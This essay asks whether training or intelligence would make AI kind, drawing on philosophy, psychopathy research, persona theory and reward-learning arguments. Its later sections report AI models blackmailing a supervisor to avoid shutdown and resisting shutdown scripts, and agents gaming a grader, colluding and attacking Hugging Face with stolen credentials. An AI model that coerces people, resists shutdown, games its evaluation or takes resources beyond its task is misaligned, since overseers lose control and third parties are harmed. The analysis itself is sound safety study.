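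Each part of the combination is controversial among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, while 45% favoured the opposite view. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these philosophers would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether either view is true. Many internalists also hold weaker versions, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or other motives can override the moral one.

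Even strong internalism offers less protection than it seems to. Its critics often point to amoralists, people who can give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists reply that such a person isn't judging anything to be wrong, and is only using the word as others do. Dung responds that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict that intelligent people will be motivated to act morally. If a superintelligence declared that killing was wrong and then killed everybody, strong internalism would imply only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement.

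Acting on the moral truth might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if only pleasure mattered. A superintelligence that knew and obeyed this truth would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement, so it would replace them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans and other animals would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure. A machine devoted to acting morally would accept this only if it were morally permissible. Müller and Cannon likewise concede that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was ethically best.

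### Understanding people without caring about them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another being thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it, so that the other's suffering counts as a reason to act. The first premise of the popular argument establishes at most cognitive empathy, but the conclusion requires affective empathy. Studying people with psychopathic traits, such as shallow emotions and a readiness to manipulate others, can help show whether humans can have one kind of empathy without the other.

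Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, tested 227 students and other adults. Participants looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. For each photograph, they chose which of four words best described what the person felt, a measure of cognitive empathy, and then rated how much they empathised with that person, a measure of affective empathy. They also filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

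After the researchers controlled for age and gender, people with more psychopathic traits reported less affective empathy. The correlation was −0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that either measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The correlation between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Across the whole sample, skill at identifying feelings also had almost no relation to how much people said they shared them (−0.06). If understanding reliably produced concern, one would expect a clearly positive correlation. However, the test of understanding was only moderately reliable, which makes a weak link harder to detect, and choosing the right word for a face is much less than fully understanding someone's suffering.

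Studies of prisoners and violent men give some support to the same pattern. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, asked 204 convicts in a Spanish prison to identify mental states from 36 photographs of eyes. A researcher had scored each of them for psychopathy using interviews and records. Overall psychopathy scores weren't significantly related to performance on the test. Those who did better had slightly higher scores for the lifestyle traits of psychopathy, but this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for age. The study didn't measure concern for others. Winter, Spengler and colleagues (2017), in *Social cognition in aggressive offenders*, showed emotional videos to 29 men with a history of serious assault and 32 other participants. The violent men responded with less empathy to the suffering of others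 but were just as good at working out what people were thinking. The researchers chose these men for their violence, so they weren't necessarily psychopathic.

Other findings are mixed. Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013), in *Empathic competencies in violent offenders*, compared 30 violent offenders with 30 other men and found the offenders less accurate only at recognising emotions, which is nearly the reverse of what Winter and colleagues found. Reviews of many studies also disagree. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* cites pooled evidence that psychopathic people can process other people's distress normally when they attend to it explicitly. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* reports two recent meta-analyses that found deficits in both kinds of empathy, with the affective deficit slightly larger. Utanğaç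 and Lander also mention work by Larsen and colleagues, who found no consistent empathy deficit in psychopathy.

The results depend partly on how researchers measure empathy. In Utanğaç and Lander's study, people with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower (a correlation of −0.55), even though they did about as well as others on the test. The results may also depend on which traits researchers count as psychopathic. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* found that men with high psychopathy scores reported less concern for others and more difficulty taking other people's perspectives on a questionnaire. After the researchers adjusted for the overlap between these two measures, only the difference in concern remained. But the antisocial side of psychopathy, considered separately, was associated with poorer perspective-taking.

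So the evidence doesn't show that psychopaths in general understand others perfectly and lack only concern. But the second premise is universal, so the weaker finding that some people understand others well and exploit that understanding still counts against it. Utanğaç and Lander also cite a brain-imaging study in which psychopathic offenders showed reduced activity in regions associated with empathy when they simply watched emotional scenes, but normal activity when the researchers told them to empathise. That suggests they had at least some capacity for empathy but did not use it spontaneously.

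A defender can answer that these people don't fully understand suffering, since they would care if they did. This resembles the strong internalist's reply about amoralists, and it has the same problem. If "full understanding" includes caring by definition, the second premise becomes true, but the first loses its support. A superintelligence might predict every human feeling and action without fully understanding them in that sense, and those predictions would be enough for it to deceive or overpower people.

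### Does cooperation show concern?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an optimistic argument that a clever AI would surely value fairness, because lying and cheating would give it a bad reputation and lose it chances to trade. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate, helps show what this argument is missing. Both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain in that round by cheating.

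In a hypothetical game with repeated rounds, a completely selfish player faces a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. Each player earns 3 in a round where both cooperate and 1 where neither does, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 5.

| Chance of another round | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from cheating at once |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 |
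| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 |

In a repeated game where another round is likely, a selfish player who thinks ahead will cooperate, while one who considers only the present round will cheat and end up with less. Greater intelligence could therefore increase cooperation without increasing concern for others.

If researchers found that more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games, the finding would be hard to interpret. While another round is likely, players may cooperate because they care about the other player or because they expect to benefit later. Once another round is unlikely, a selfish player has a reason to cheat, but a player who cares about the other may still cooperate.

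A better test would let people give money to a stranger who could never reward or punish them. Even if more intelligent people gave more, they belong to a species that already has affective empathy, and their intelligence might only help them act on it. A superintelligence without that empathy might cooperate only while it needed or feared people, like Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates the digits of pi.

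### What orthogonality leaves open

There is a strong case against the popular claim that a superintelligence must be kind. That claim could hold only if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, and even then people would have to hope that the moral truth was good for humans. But this doesn't show that an unkind superintelligence is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. The arguments from Bostrom, Dung and Häggström support the first claim, but the second would need evidence about how AIs acquire their goals. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be difficult in practice, even if the combination is possible.

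Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a possible middle ground between strict orthogonality and the Tall Order. An AI that revises its goals over time might eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable sets of goals, some good for people and some not. The goals it started with would then determine which set it reached. Under strict orthogonality, it could settle on almost any goals, while under the Tall Order it could settle on only one set.

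Dung offers some evidence from real systems. With reinforcement learning, developers can train an AI to excel at nearly any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing AIs have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing as their designers intended. Becoming more skilled evidently didn't change what they pursued. But these skills were narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. He is also unsure how far his reasoning applies to systems that learn in other ways. A language model acquires much of its ability by predicting what people write, so its abilities and any motives it has may come from the same source, unlike those of a game-playing program.

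## Does training on human text and human feedback produce human empathy?

Another form of the empathy objection, which doesn't depend on the AI being clever, holds that an AI would learn to care about people from the people who taught it, much as a child does. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026) makes this case by drawing on Adam Smith, who argued in 1759 that people learn morality by living among others and noticing how they judge behaviour. In time, a person imagines an "impartial spectator", a fair and well-informed judge, and wants to deserve praise as well as receive it. Human raters likewise steer a language model towards conduct that people approve of.

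The essay concedes that a system trained on approval learns to win praise, which is different from deserving it. It answers that Smith's spectator also grows out of a desire for praise, and that companies now have models judge their own answers against written principles. But Smith assumed that people already care what happens to others. Someone who sees a beggar with a missing hand can imagine his pain by remembering their own broken wrist. A language model has no such memories, and Il Foglio describes machines as having the grammar of morality without its motivation. The objection therefore holds only if training supplies the motivation that Smith assumed.

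### Where human kindness may come from

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at how that motivation arose. Our ancestors lived in competing groups and needed to know who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use their own brain as a model of another person's, because the two were similar. They could briefly adopt the other person's beliefs and wishes and see what thoughts followed. On this account, the pretence also affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on a stranger's toe.

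In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, human kindness is a by-product of feelings that took the place of reasoning. Humans needed friendship, romantic love and family love before they were clever enough to work out whom to help, so these feelings blurred into a general goodwill. A species that was better at mathematics when it began to live in groups might have evolved more exact instincts, such as helping a relative who shares half its genes more than one who shares an eighth. Yudkowsky and Soares think accidents of culture also contributed, and that the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God played a large part in ending most slavery. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders.

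They admit that the real story is probably more complicated and may have begun long before primates. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give a future AI good motives, proposes more specifically that the brain has an innate "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. A related "Approval Reward" operates when the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride and a wish to live up to your own standards. He also lists two rewards that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them.

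Neither account is established, and they differ over how much of kindness is accidental. But in both, experience shapes something already in the brain. Even if they are wrong about the details and human sympathy grew out of parental care, for instance, an AI would still need some equivalent of it.

### A child's upbringing and a model's training

| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A brain with innate drives, some of them social | Weights with no such drives |
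| How it learns what others feel | Partly by using its own brain as a template | By adjusting its weights until it predicts text better |
| What counts as success early on | Food, comfort, company, other people's pleasure | Accurate prediction |
| What shapes it later | Years among equals, who can refuse to play, retaliate or forgive | Ratings of its answers and rewards for completed tasks |

A language model has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't understand a stubbed toe by imagining its own. It has to build its model of creatures unlike itself from text. Raters later compare its answers, but their feedback only records a preference between answers, and a child might learn much more than that from a friend's reaction.

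Some researchers think these differences matter less than they appear to. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, imagines an AI with a loving mother, other children to play with and a society to join. He argues that its training data and procedure would affect its character more than its hardware or network design. Part of his evidence is that accurate image-recognition networks tend to learn the same basic features, such as detectors for curves. He reasons that values consist of concepts, so whatever leads capable minds to the same concepts may also lead them to similar values. He expects that octopuses clever enough to invent modern AI would have reasonably human values, because they would have had to cooperate in enormous groups to make computer chips.

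Byrnes replied that a rock raised by a loving family just sits there. When Viteri objected that a rock isn't an AI, Byrnes described a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same home as a human child but learns only chess. Byrnes argued that children play with one another because a play drive in their brains makes them want to. He also considered an AI that learns only to predict what people will say. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but if engineers gave this AI an internal signal for hunger, it would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict other people's words.

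Viteri answered that developers could shape how an AI interacts with its surroundings without hand-coding human values, and that GPT-4 had learned many human concepts without a body. The dispute is partly about words, because Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts whatever the programmers put in as nature. They agree that somebody has to decide what the AI will learn from its experiences. At present, developers train AIs to predict text, earn high ratings and complete tasks, and none of these is a drive to play or to sympathise.

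Viteri's position also doesn't fully support the empathy objection. He expects an AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it might kill people early on and later regret it. He therefore wants researchers to make sure that an AI becomes wise before it becomes powerful.

### The actress who doesn't get drunk

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model could predict human feelings well without having anything like them. They give the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say next. She studies them as individuals, just as a language model predicts particular speakers rather than an average one. She becomes very good at this without getting drunk. Drunkenness might make her confuse one drunk with another, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve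 her predictions would adjust it away from drunkenness. She could even play one of the drunks on stage while sober, by predicting what he would do and then doing it.

They apply the same reasoning to emotions. A person can predict an angry friend by letting part of herself become angry, because their brains are alike. A language model starts out unlike the people it has to predict, so they see no reason for it to predict them the same way. They imagine a company training an AI only on kind things people have written. They say its words might make them cry, but "it wouldn't be real".

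The example works better for drunkenness than for kindness. Drunkenness makes an actress worse at her job, but a kind actress can still play a convincing murderer. Training for prediction therefore gives no reason to remove kindness from the predictor, or to add it. The example also assumes that the performer has a life and wishes of her own. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that something unknown and not very human lies behind a language model's performance, but there might be nothing with goals behind it.

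### The AI as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained language model to an author. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what Linda and David each know and want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction AIs. Later training selects and refines one of these, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

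If this is right, one can predict what the Assistant will do much as one predicts what a character in a novel will do. A compassionate Assistant would respond to suffering the way compassionate people do in the text it learned from. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training, which developers don't have to work to produce. Anthropic sells such an Assistant and so has an obvious interest in this view, but Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to several earlier writers inside and outside the company.

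The theory explains why narrow training can change a model's behaviour widely. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it began to express a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, a training example works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A model might start out confident that the Assistant is a competent and honest programmer, but an example in which the Assistant adds a security flaw nobody requested would lower that confidence.

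| Kind of programmer | Probability before | Chance of adding such a flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Careless | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 72% |

Malice is now the most likely explanation for the insecure code, so the model will tend to give malicious answers on other subjects too. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, an honest programmer would have been about as willing to write it as a malicious one, so the probabilities would hardly have changed. This fits the finding that models don't become broadly malicious when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. But Marks and colleagues think real training only partly resembles updating probabilities in this way.

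If the persona view is right, the Assistant probably has human-like motives, but they may be bad ones. Human writing includes many characters who would kill a relative for an inheritance. The Assistant character is also an AI, so the model may draw on stories about murderous computers when predicting how the Assistant would behave. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

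If the simulated Assistant character's compassion reliably kept it from harming people for gain, that compassion would protect them whether or not the character felt anything. But this requires the character to control what the system does.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about this. On one view, the language model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled alien that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the part. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's actress, except that the actress is human. On the opposite view, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. One possibility in between is that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

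Some observations are evidence against the existence of a powerful shoggoth. Even after later training, models mostly continue text as pretrained models do when the input isn't formatted as a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without this formatting, it treated the request as a line from a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. This behavior looks more like prediction than the pursuit of hidden goals.

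Other observations cast doubt on the simplest operating-system view. In one test, a user's message explained that a coin toss would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a task it preferred or one it disliked, and the researchers let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model typically showed no such preference across variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think the observations settle the matter.

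The theory may also become less accurate, since it fits best if later training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without any human examples, so those programs' pursuit of victory didn't come from a human character. As developers give language models more training of this sort, the models could develop goals that belong to none of the personas. A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to *The persona selection model* by pointing to a forecast in which such training distorts the existing persona. Marks and colleagues accept that the risk may grow, but in their experience the theory predicted behaviour as well in 2025, when companies greatly expanded later training, as it had before.

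### From knowing what people want to wanting it

Carlsmith thinks the order in which an AI learns things may help. Natural selection couldn't make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently no human had the concept of genetic fitness. It gave them other desires instead. A language model, by contrast, learns very early what people mean by "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". It already has these concepts when developers begin to shape its motives, so the motives can form around them.

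Carlsmith grants that a mind can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. He also finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look strange if we fully understood them. But he doesn't think an AI has to work like a human inside to behave well. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use. If he is right, training is more likely to succeed, provided that feedback attaches motives to the right concepts. Feedback can fail to do this in two ways.

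One problem is reward misspecification, in which developers reward a stand-in for what they want. Suppose raters score an AI's answers to worried patients. They give 1 to a comforting answer that they believe, 0.6 to bad news told honestly, and 0 to a comforting answer that they recognise as false. If they detect a comforting lie with probability *d*, it scores 1 − *d* on average, which is more than honest bad news scores whenever *d* is below 0.4. As the AI gets better at lying, lying gets the higher score more often. Byrnes, who writes about a different kind of AI, expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because a listener's immediate reaction depends on how the speaker comes across. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he gives the extreme example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good feedback.

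Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. This can happen even if raters score every response correctly. Suppose an AI talks to frightened people, and its raters always know whether it has helped them. In these conversations, people who feel better stop saying that they are afraid. The AI might come to care about how people feel, or it might only want the complaints to stop, and it would get top scores either way. If it only wants the complaints to stop and someone then puts it in charge of the medicines in a care home, it has a reason to sedate the residents.

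More perceptive raters would make it harder to gain by lying to patients, but they wouldn't have prevented the trouble in the care home, where the raters were already perfect. Developers would have needed to train the AI in more kinds of situations, including some where it could silence people without helping them. This should at least reduce simple confusions. An AI that had practised in hospitals, prisons and nurseries would be less likely to mistake quiet for contentment.

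Broad training works less well on an AI that understands what its developers want but doesn't share their aims. If the AI expects good behaviour to bring it high ratings or more freedom later, it will behave well across training settings such as nurseries, prisons and hospitals. Training will improve its knowledge of what people want, since that knowledge earns reward whether or not the AI cares about their wishes. Training will improve its motives only if an AI that cares behaves differently from one that pretends to care, in ways the raters can see.

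A defender might reply that training might produce real care because it is simpler than pretending. A pretender needs a separate goal and has to work out each time how a caring AI would act. Marks and colleagues make a related argument that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, and a model that can simulate a caring person has much of what it needs to care. But wanting high ratings is simple too. Which motive is easier to learn depends on how the model represents them, and nobody can determine that by reasoning alone.

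### An AI also lacks evolved selfishness

An AI that inherits no kindness from human evolution inherits no aggression from it either. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Shermer (2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thinks AI might just as well develop along "female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. In a passage introducing his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate.

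Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, fears that AIs will acquire these traits anyway, because competition between companies and between armies exposes them to natural selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, disputes this. Natural selection requires individuals to vary, to pass on their traits and to reproduce at different rates because of those traits. Boudry's own summary of the paper, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), accepts that AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build different models, develop new ones from old ones and abandon the failures. But dogs meet the same conditions, and most dogs are friendly, because breeders decide which ones have puppies. Animals are domesticated when people control their reproduction, and Boudry thinks AIs qualify because people choose which ones to develop and release.

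Domesticated animals keep some of their wild nature even after thousands of years of breeding. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle when people try to kill them. But an AI needn't start with a survival instinct that developers would have to remove. Hendrycks answers that rivalry will push companies and governments towards the most effective AIs, including deceptive ones with weak moral constraints. Boudry points to aviation, where companies compete fiercely and flying has become much safer because passengers demand it. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, since the aviation industry can survive a crash and learn from it.

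Breeding is also limited because, as Darwin wrote in a passage Boudry quotes, people can select only for "external and visible characters". That is usually enough with dogs, because an aggressive puppy doesn't understand that pretending to be gentle would help it get chosen for breeding. An AI that understood how developers choose between models could have a reason to seem tame.

Omohundro's chess robot also doesn't need an evolved instinct to resist being unplugged. It resists because it can't play chess without power. Boudry replies in an essay for Human Progress that no chess program resists being switched off, even when it is about to win. He would give future AIs goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to new instructions, with a reward of zero for resisting shutdown. However, an ordinary chess program has no information about its power supply, so its good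 behaviour is little evidence of how an AI with that information would behave. An AI with the conditional goals Boudry describes would be much safer, but developers can instil those goals by penalising resistance only as far as they can detect it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also maintains that the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected.

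Language models complicate the comparison with animals because they learn from text written by evolved creatures. Boudry concedes that their ability to imitate human lying and manipulation is a genuine concern. If human writing can pass on compassion, it can presumably pass on greed as well. If it can pass on neither, the AI has no wish to dominate people but also no concern for them, which makes it the indifferent machine that pessimists fear. An optimist who expects an AI to absorb our compassion without our greed is therefore relying on developers to select one and remove the other.

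Boudry makes an exception for AIs that compete without human supervision. If they escaped and copied themselves, like domestic animals going feral, selection could make them selfish. He thinks governments should probably ban AIs that replicate themselves.

### Giving an AI the missing drives

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI. According to BetaKit, he told a conference in Toronto that we should think of AIs as our mothers and of ourselves as babies. He chose this relationship because it is an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He wants AIs to care more about us than about themselves, and he thinks only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones.

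Hinton called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". It specifies a motive but doesn't provide a way to produce one. An AI could learn what devotion looks like from stories about devoted mothers, and raters would reward the devotion they could see, but the AI still might not want what a devoted mother wants. If training did produce that motive, people might be happy and safe but have no say in their future. A baby can summon its mother, but she decides where it lives and what it eats until it grows up, and people might never outgrow their AI.

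Byrnes makes a more detailed proposal in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. It concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as a human brain does, with built-in rewards that programmers can write, so it may not apply to language models. He suggests giving this AI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leaving out the two hostile ones. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. The desire for approval should counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting people's wishes. But an AI that cared too much about approval might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes thinks the right balance between the two might work, but he doesn't know what it is. He expects even his favourite plan for using such an AI to fail, although the alternatives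 he can think of seem worse.

His proposal also tries to explain why people can remain kind when nobody is watching. If an AI's rewards depend only on its visible behaviour, it can learn that breaking rules is rewarded as long as no one finds out. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in return for destroying a distant planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Nobody would know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise a suffering person when it can see faces and hear voices, and stops revising this knowledge when no one is there. Thinking about distant victims therefore doesn't gradually teach someone not to care about them.

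To copy this arrangement, engineers would have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions, make sure it used them when it thought about people, and connect them to its rewards. They would also have to get the range of things it empathized with right. The AI might care no more about humans than most humans care about bacteria if the range were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it were too wide.

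Byrnes hasn't worked out how long engineers should keep teaching the AI what counts as good or bad, and he finds the results unacceptable whether they stop or continue indefinitely. Suppose they teach it to recognise happiness by labelling examples. If they continue indefinitely, it will eventually meet cases where the labels are wrong, such as a drug that makes miserable people smile, and those errors will shape what it wants. If they stop, the AI will go on learning about the world while its idea of happiness stays fixed. After enough new discoveries and inventions, that idea may no longer match what the engineers meant.

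## What do tests and incidents show about the values of current AI systems?

A language model's conduct is evidence of whether it cares about people, a question that arguments about training can't settle. Researchers put models in situations where harming someone would help the model, and investigators can also study several real incidents from the summer of 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can look for a motive as well as a result. This reasoning is only partial evidence of motive, because it may leave out something that influenced the act.

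### Threatening a model with shutdown

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other scenarios in Anthropic's research on what it calls "agentic misalignment" gave a model facing replacement the chance to let a person die.

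The blackmail shows that Claude's training hadn't ruled out coercing a person. It is harder to establish why Claude did it. The model may have valued its own survival or wanted to continue its work. It may also have been continuing a story, since the emails contained both a threat and a secret it could use to remove that threat, as a thriller might. Real inboxes rarely contain both, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often a model in everyday use would blackmail anyone.

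Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test, which covered only resistance to shutdown. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they warned the model that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

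Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they also told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Resistance fell to 2% when they said this instruction took priority over any other.

Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the team explained how they should shut themselves down. Resistance also disappeared when the team explained that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable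 one. A model whose main goal was survival should have resisted more in that case.

The goal of finishing a task explains these results better than a goal of surviving. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either. The important difference is that a clear enough instruction changed what these models were trying to do, while no instruction would make the robot give up chess.

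Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act to prevent it, but he doesn't accept that they would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in which continuing did no serious harm. One of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that persisted after models were told to allow shutdown, though o3 and GPT-5 also resisted before they were given that instruction. These three models date from 2025, so the rates may not describe the systems in use in late 2026.

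### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The model that turned malicious after learning to write insecure code is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but stronger on some questions than on others.

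Researchers tried to teach a model the narrow lesson without the wider damage by changing its learning schedule, which controls how strongly training adjusts the weights at each stage. They found no run that learned the lesson equally well and behaved clearly better on other subjects. They also found that the model's internal activity when it read a test question, before any of the narrow training, could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Its behavior therefore seems to have varied across questions partly because of what it had already learned. The narrow training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated test questions.

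These findings fit the view that training selects a persona, though they don't prove it. They also make a model's good behaviour look less secure, because a developer could damage it while teaching the model something else. The same process might help developers if good lessons spread as easily as bad ones, but that needs its own evidence. The researchers measured emergent misalignment by scoring models' answers to questions, and a model might not act as cruelly or as kindly as its answers suggest.

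### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work by themselves over many steps, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

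METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of why the agents acted as they did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written in their reasoning.

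The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. They believed the scoring program would check the record of their work and fail them for not using the flaw, so they looked for a way to fool the program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the record, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answer they already had.

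METR had AI systems examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
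| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons involves wanting to hurt anybody. But two thirds of the agents, in pursuit of a test score, showed an interest in acquiring computers or credentials, the sort of instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The attack supports the claim that capable agents with a limited goal will sometimes take resources that don't belong to them, but it doesn't show that they would go on to disempower humanity.

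Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't delete or restart the company's machines because of the ethical risk. A more typical agent admitted the attack was out of scope and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

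In another case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. But this exchange took place during a hacking campaign, and the second agent had itself found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. Their scruple about social engineering blocked one route to the data but left others open, much as in Carlsmith's nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

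None of the agents alerted a human. METR's search of all the records found only three to six that considered it, and they typically decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. It would be surprising if 700 human contractors broke into a company and none of them told anyone. This is a serious problem for the claim that models have absorbed ordinary human decency from training. But the agents saw servers and files rather than suffering people, so the attack wasn't a direct test of empathy.

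The agents showed something like concern for one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or ruin their chance of passing. Those experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, although many of the agents that ran them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. About 95% of the agents were also copies of the same model, and Bostrom had pointed out that software with many copies loses little when one of them stops. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped one another even if they felt no kindness.

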